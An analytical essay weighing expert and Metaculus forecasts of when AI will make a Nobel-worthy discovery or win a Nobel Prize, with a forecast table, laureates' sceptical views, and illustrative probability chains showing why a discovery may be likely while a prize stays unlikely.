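Most of the well-known forecasts are about what AI will be able to do or discover, but Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) is about an AI receiving a prize. The table lists both kinds.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross King | October 2025 | AI becomes good enough to win Nobel Prizes | 10 to 50 years away |
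| Sam Rodriques | October 2025 | AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | 2030 at the latest |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | A model works at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | Not far off 2026 or 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | People and AI jointly make a Nobel-worthy discovery | Within twelve months |
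| Metaculus users | June 2026 copy | An AI wins a Nobel Prize | Median of June 2039 |
| Omar Yaghi | July 2026 | AI matters more than people in prizewinning research | Not in his lifetime |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more guarded than summaries of his view suggest. In a Davos discussion transcribed in dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), the moderator reminded him of his forecast for 2026 or 2027. He replied, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off." He said models good at coding and AI research would speed up work on the next models, but making chips and training models would still take time. He could easily imagine the process taking a few years, though not much longer.

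Amodei's forecast is about ability, so a model could meet it without discovering anything. It is also very broad, since the moderator described a model that can do everything a person could do. In December 2026, AI falls well short of that. The best agent still fails most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which require much less than Nobel-level work. The forecast's original range ends in another year.

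Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is usually considered the more cautious of the two. In Davos, he said that mathematics and coding are easier to automate because their results can be verified, while checking a new chemical compound may require an experiment. He also thought that AI lacked the ability to come up with questions or hypotheses, which he called "the highest level of scientific creativity". Even so, he gives even odds that an AI will have every human cognitive ability by about 2030. Those abilities include choosing research questions, so his forecast implies even odds that AI will by then have the abilities that the Nobel Turing Challenge requires. King, one of the challenge's organisers, puts the earliest date around 2035.

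Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the forecast with the nearest deadline, May 2027. It requires much less autonomy than the Nobel Turing Challenge, because people can share the work. If "Nobel-worthy" refers only to the importance of a result, there is a strong case that the Riemann proof fulfilled his forecast after six months. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, who called the proof the biggest thing he thinks has ever happened in mathematics. If the discovery has to be in a field with a Nobel Prize, the forecast is still open, and the ART enzymes don't qualify yet.

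The forecasters have interests of their own. Clark and Amodei work for a company that gains customers and investors if people expect rapid progress, and Hassabis's employer sells competing models. Rodriques runs FutureHouse, which aims to build AI that does research without people. These interests are a reason to discount their confidence, but the forecasters also see unreleased models and had better grounds than most outsiders for expecting fast progress in 2026. Bridson, who has no AI model to sell, also expects AI to bring some breakthroughs much sooner than the decades scientists had anticipated, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

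### The sceptical laureates

Stefan Hell, who won the chemistry prize in 2014, told Grove that a creative scientist also has to recognise which findings are worthwhile and show how they will change science. He compares an AI without human guidance to the Vikings, who reached America centuries before Columbus but changed little. His argument fits the ART enzymes, whose function is still unknown, but it is less convincing as a limit on AI in general, because scientists can work out why an AI's finding matters, and the result would still be a major discovery made jointly with AI.

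Walter Gilbert, a 1980 Nobel laureate, worries that models are trained on papers containing errors and invented results. He also fears that researchers who follow a model's suggestions will all ask the same narrow questions, while the big discoveries come from experiments with unexpected results. Although laboratory tests can catch the errors, they can't reveal questions nobody asked. If Gilbert is right, AI could reduce the number of surprising findings even while it increases the number of correct ones.

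Some laureates disagree. Craig Mello, who won the medicine prize in 2006, thinks AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people, particularly if it has a robot body. Levitt expects robots to be doing all experiments within ten years. Laureates know what prizewinning research involves, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how fast AI will improve, and their views vary too much to count as an expert consensus.

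### Reading the Metaculus forecast

The median forecast is June 2039, but forecasters disagree widely. Half the probability lies between November 2029 and 2081, a quarter lies earlier, and 13.6% lies after 2199. Only 70 people had made a forecast, and the question had been open since March 2022, so some may have answered before the recent advances.

The question stayed open after AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024, so their prize evidently didn't count as a win for an AI. That makes the forecast's 25% chance of a win by the end of November 2029 hard to defend. There are four rounds of prizes between the June 2026 copy of the forecast and that date, so 25% means about 7% per round. For an AI to win, the Nobel Foundation would first have to make AI eligible, and a committee would then have to choose an AI over many human candidates who have waited for decades. A chance well below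 1% per round seems more realistic until the foundation at least proposes making AI eligible.

The same site's forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were much too pessimistic. That is a reason to take short timelines for discoveries more seriously, but not for a prize to an AI, because better models can find a proof sooner but don't change whether an AI is eligible for an award.

### From longer tasks to prizes

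The forecasts that start from METR's chart rely on a chain of inferences: that models that complete longer tasks will match experts, that experts' skills will lead to discoveries, and that those discoveries will win prizes.

A model's time horizon is a poor guide to how well it does experts' work. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, METR's curve predicts success on about 68% to 78% of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours, depending on whether the slope is 0.6 or 1. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes that long, yet GPT-6 Astra passed only 21% of the projects. Both measures have risen quickly, so progress on one is some evidence of progress on the other. But the time horizon greatly overestimates how many real projects a model can finish, particularly when they involve design or video.

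Move 37 and the Riemann proof show that a model can make a discovery without matching experts. Matching experts also doesn't guarantee a discovery, since models had reached parity with professionals on GDPval months before reviewers rejected both papers in the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues. A model can make a discovery if it is exceptionally good at one kind of reasoning and someone supplies the right problem, but making one autonomously requires a wider range of skills.

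In an early attempt to measure the difference, Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues studied 57 agents, Scientific American reports. The agents completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects, from idea to report, only 1% of the time. A 30% error rate at each of 13 steps would be enough to explain the gap. The study dates from 2025, and newer agents finish whole projects more reliably, as they did in the shadow evaluation, where poor judgment was the larger obstacle.

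Winning a prize depends even less on an AI's ability. Committees consider how a discovery turned out, which people deserve credit and which other candidates are waiting. A model twice as capable might produce a result in half the time, but the physics committee would still award one prize a year.

### Why a discovery can be likely and a prize unlikely

Several steps must happen for people to win a major science prize by the end of 2030 for a discovery in which AI played the decisive role, and the combined probability falls quickly with each step. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data.

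| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to a major discovery | 0.8 | 80% |
| Other scientists validate it | 0.7 | 56% |
| AI's role proves decisive | 0.5 | 28% |
| A committee awards a prize for it by the end of 2030 | 0.1 | 2.8% |

On these numbers, a major discovery is likely, but the prize is very unlikely. Even if the discovery were certain, the final figure would rise only to 3.5%. Moving the deadline to 2045 would raise it much more, to about 17%, if the chance of an award rose from 0.1 to 0.6 and the other steps stayed the same.

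The steps also affect one another. A committee may prefer a discovery whose main ideas clearly came from people, which would make an award less likely if AI's role was decisive. A result that is easy to check could win sooner, as AlphaFold did. The calculation also covers only one discovery. If AI contributed to several, there would be more chances for a prize, though the discoveries would compete for the same few awards.

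The rules would also have to change for the prize to go to the AI itself. If that change had a 5% chance of happening by 2030, and a committee then always chose the AI over the people who worked with it, the AI's chance of winning would be 0.14%, or about one in 700.

The Riemann proof has passed the first two steps, and the third is debatable. Even if everyone agreed that Claude's role was decisive, the Clay Institute's current rules would not allow a prize before the end of 2028.
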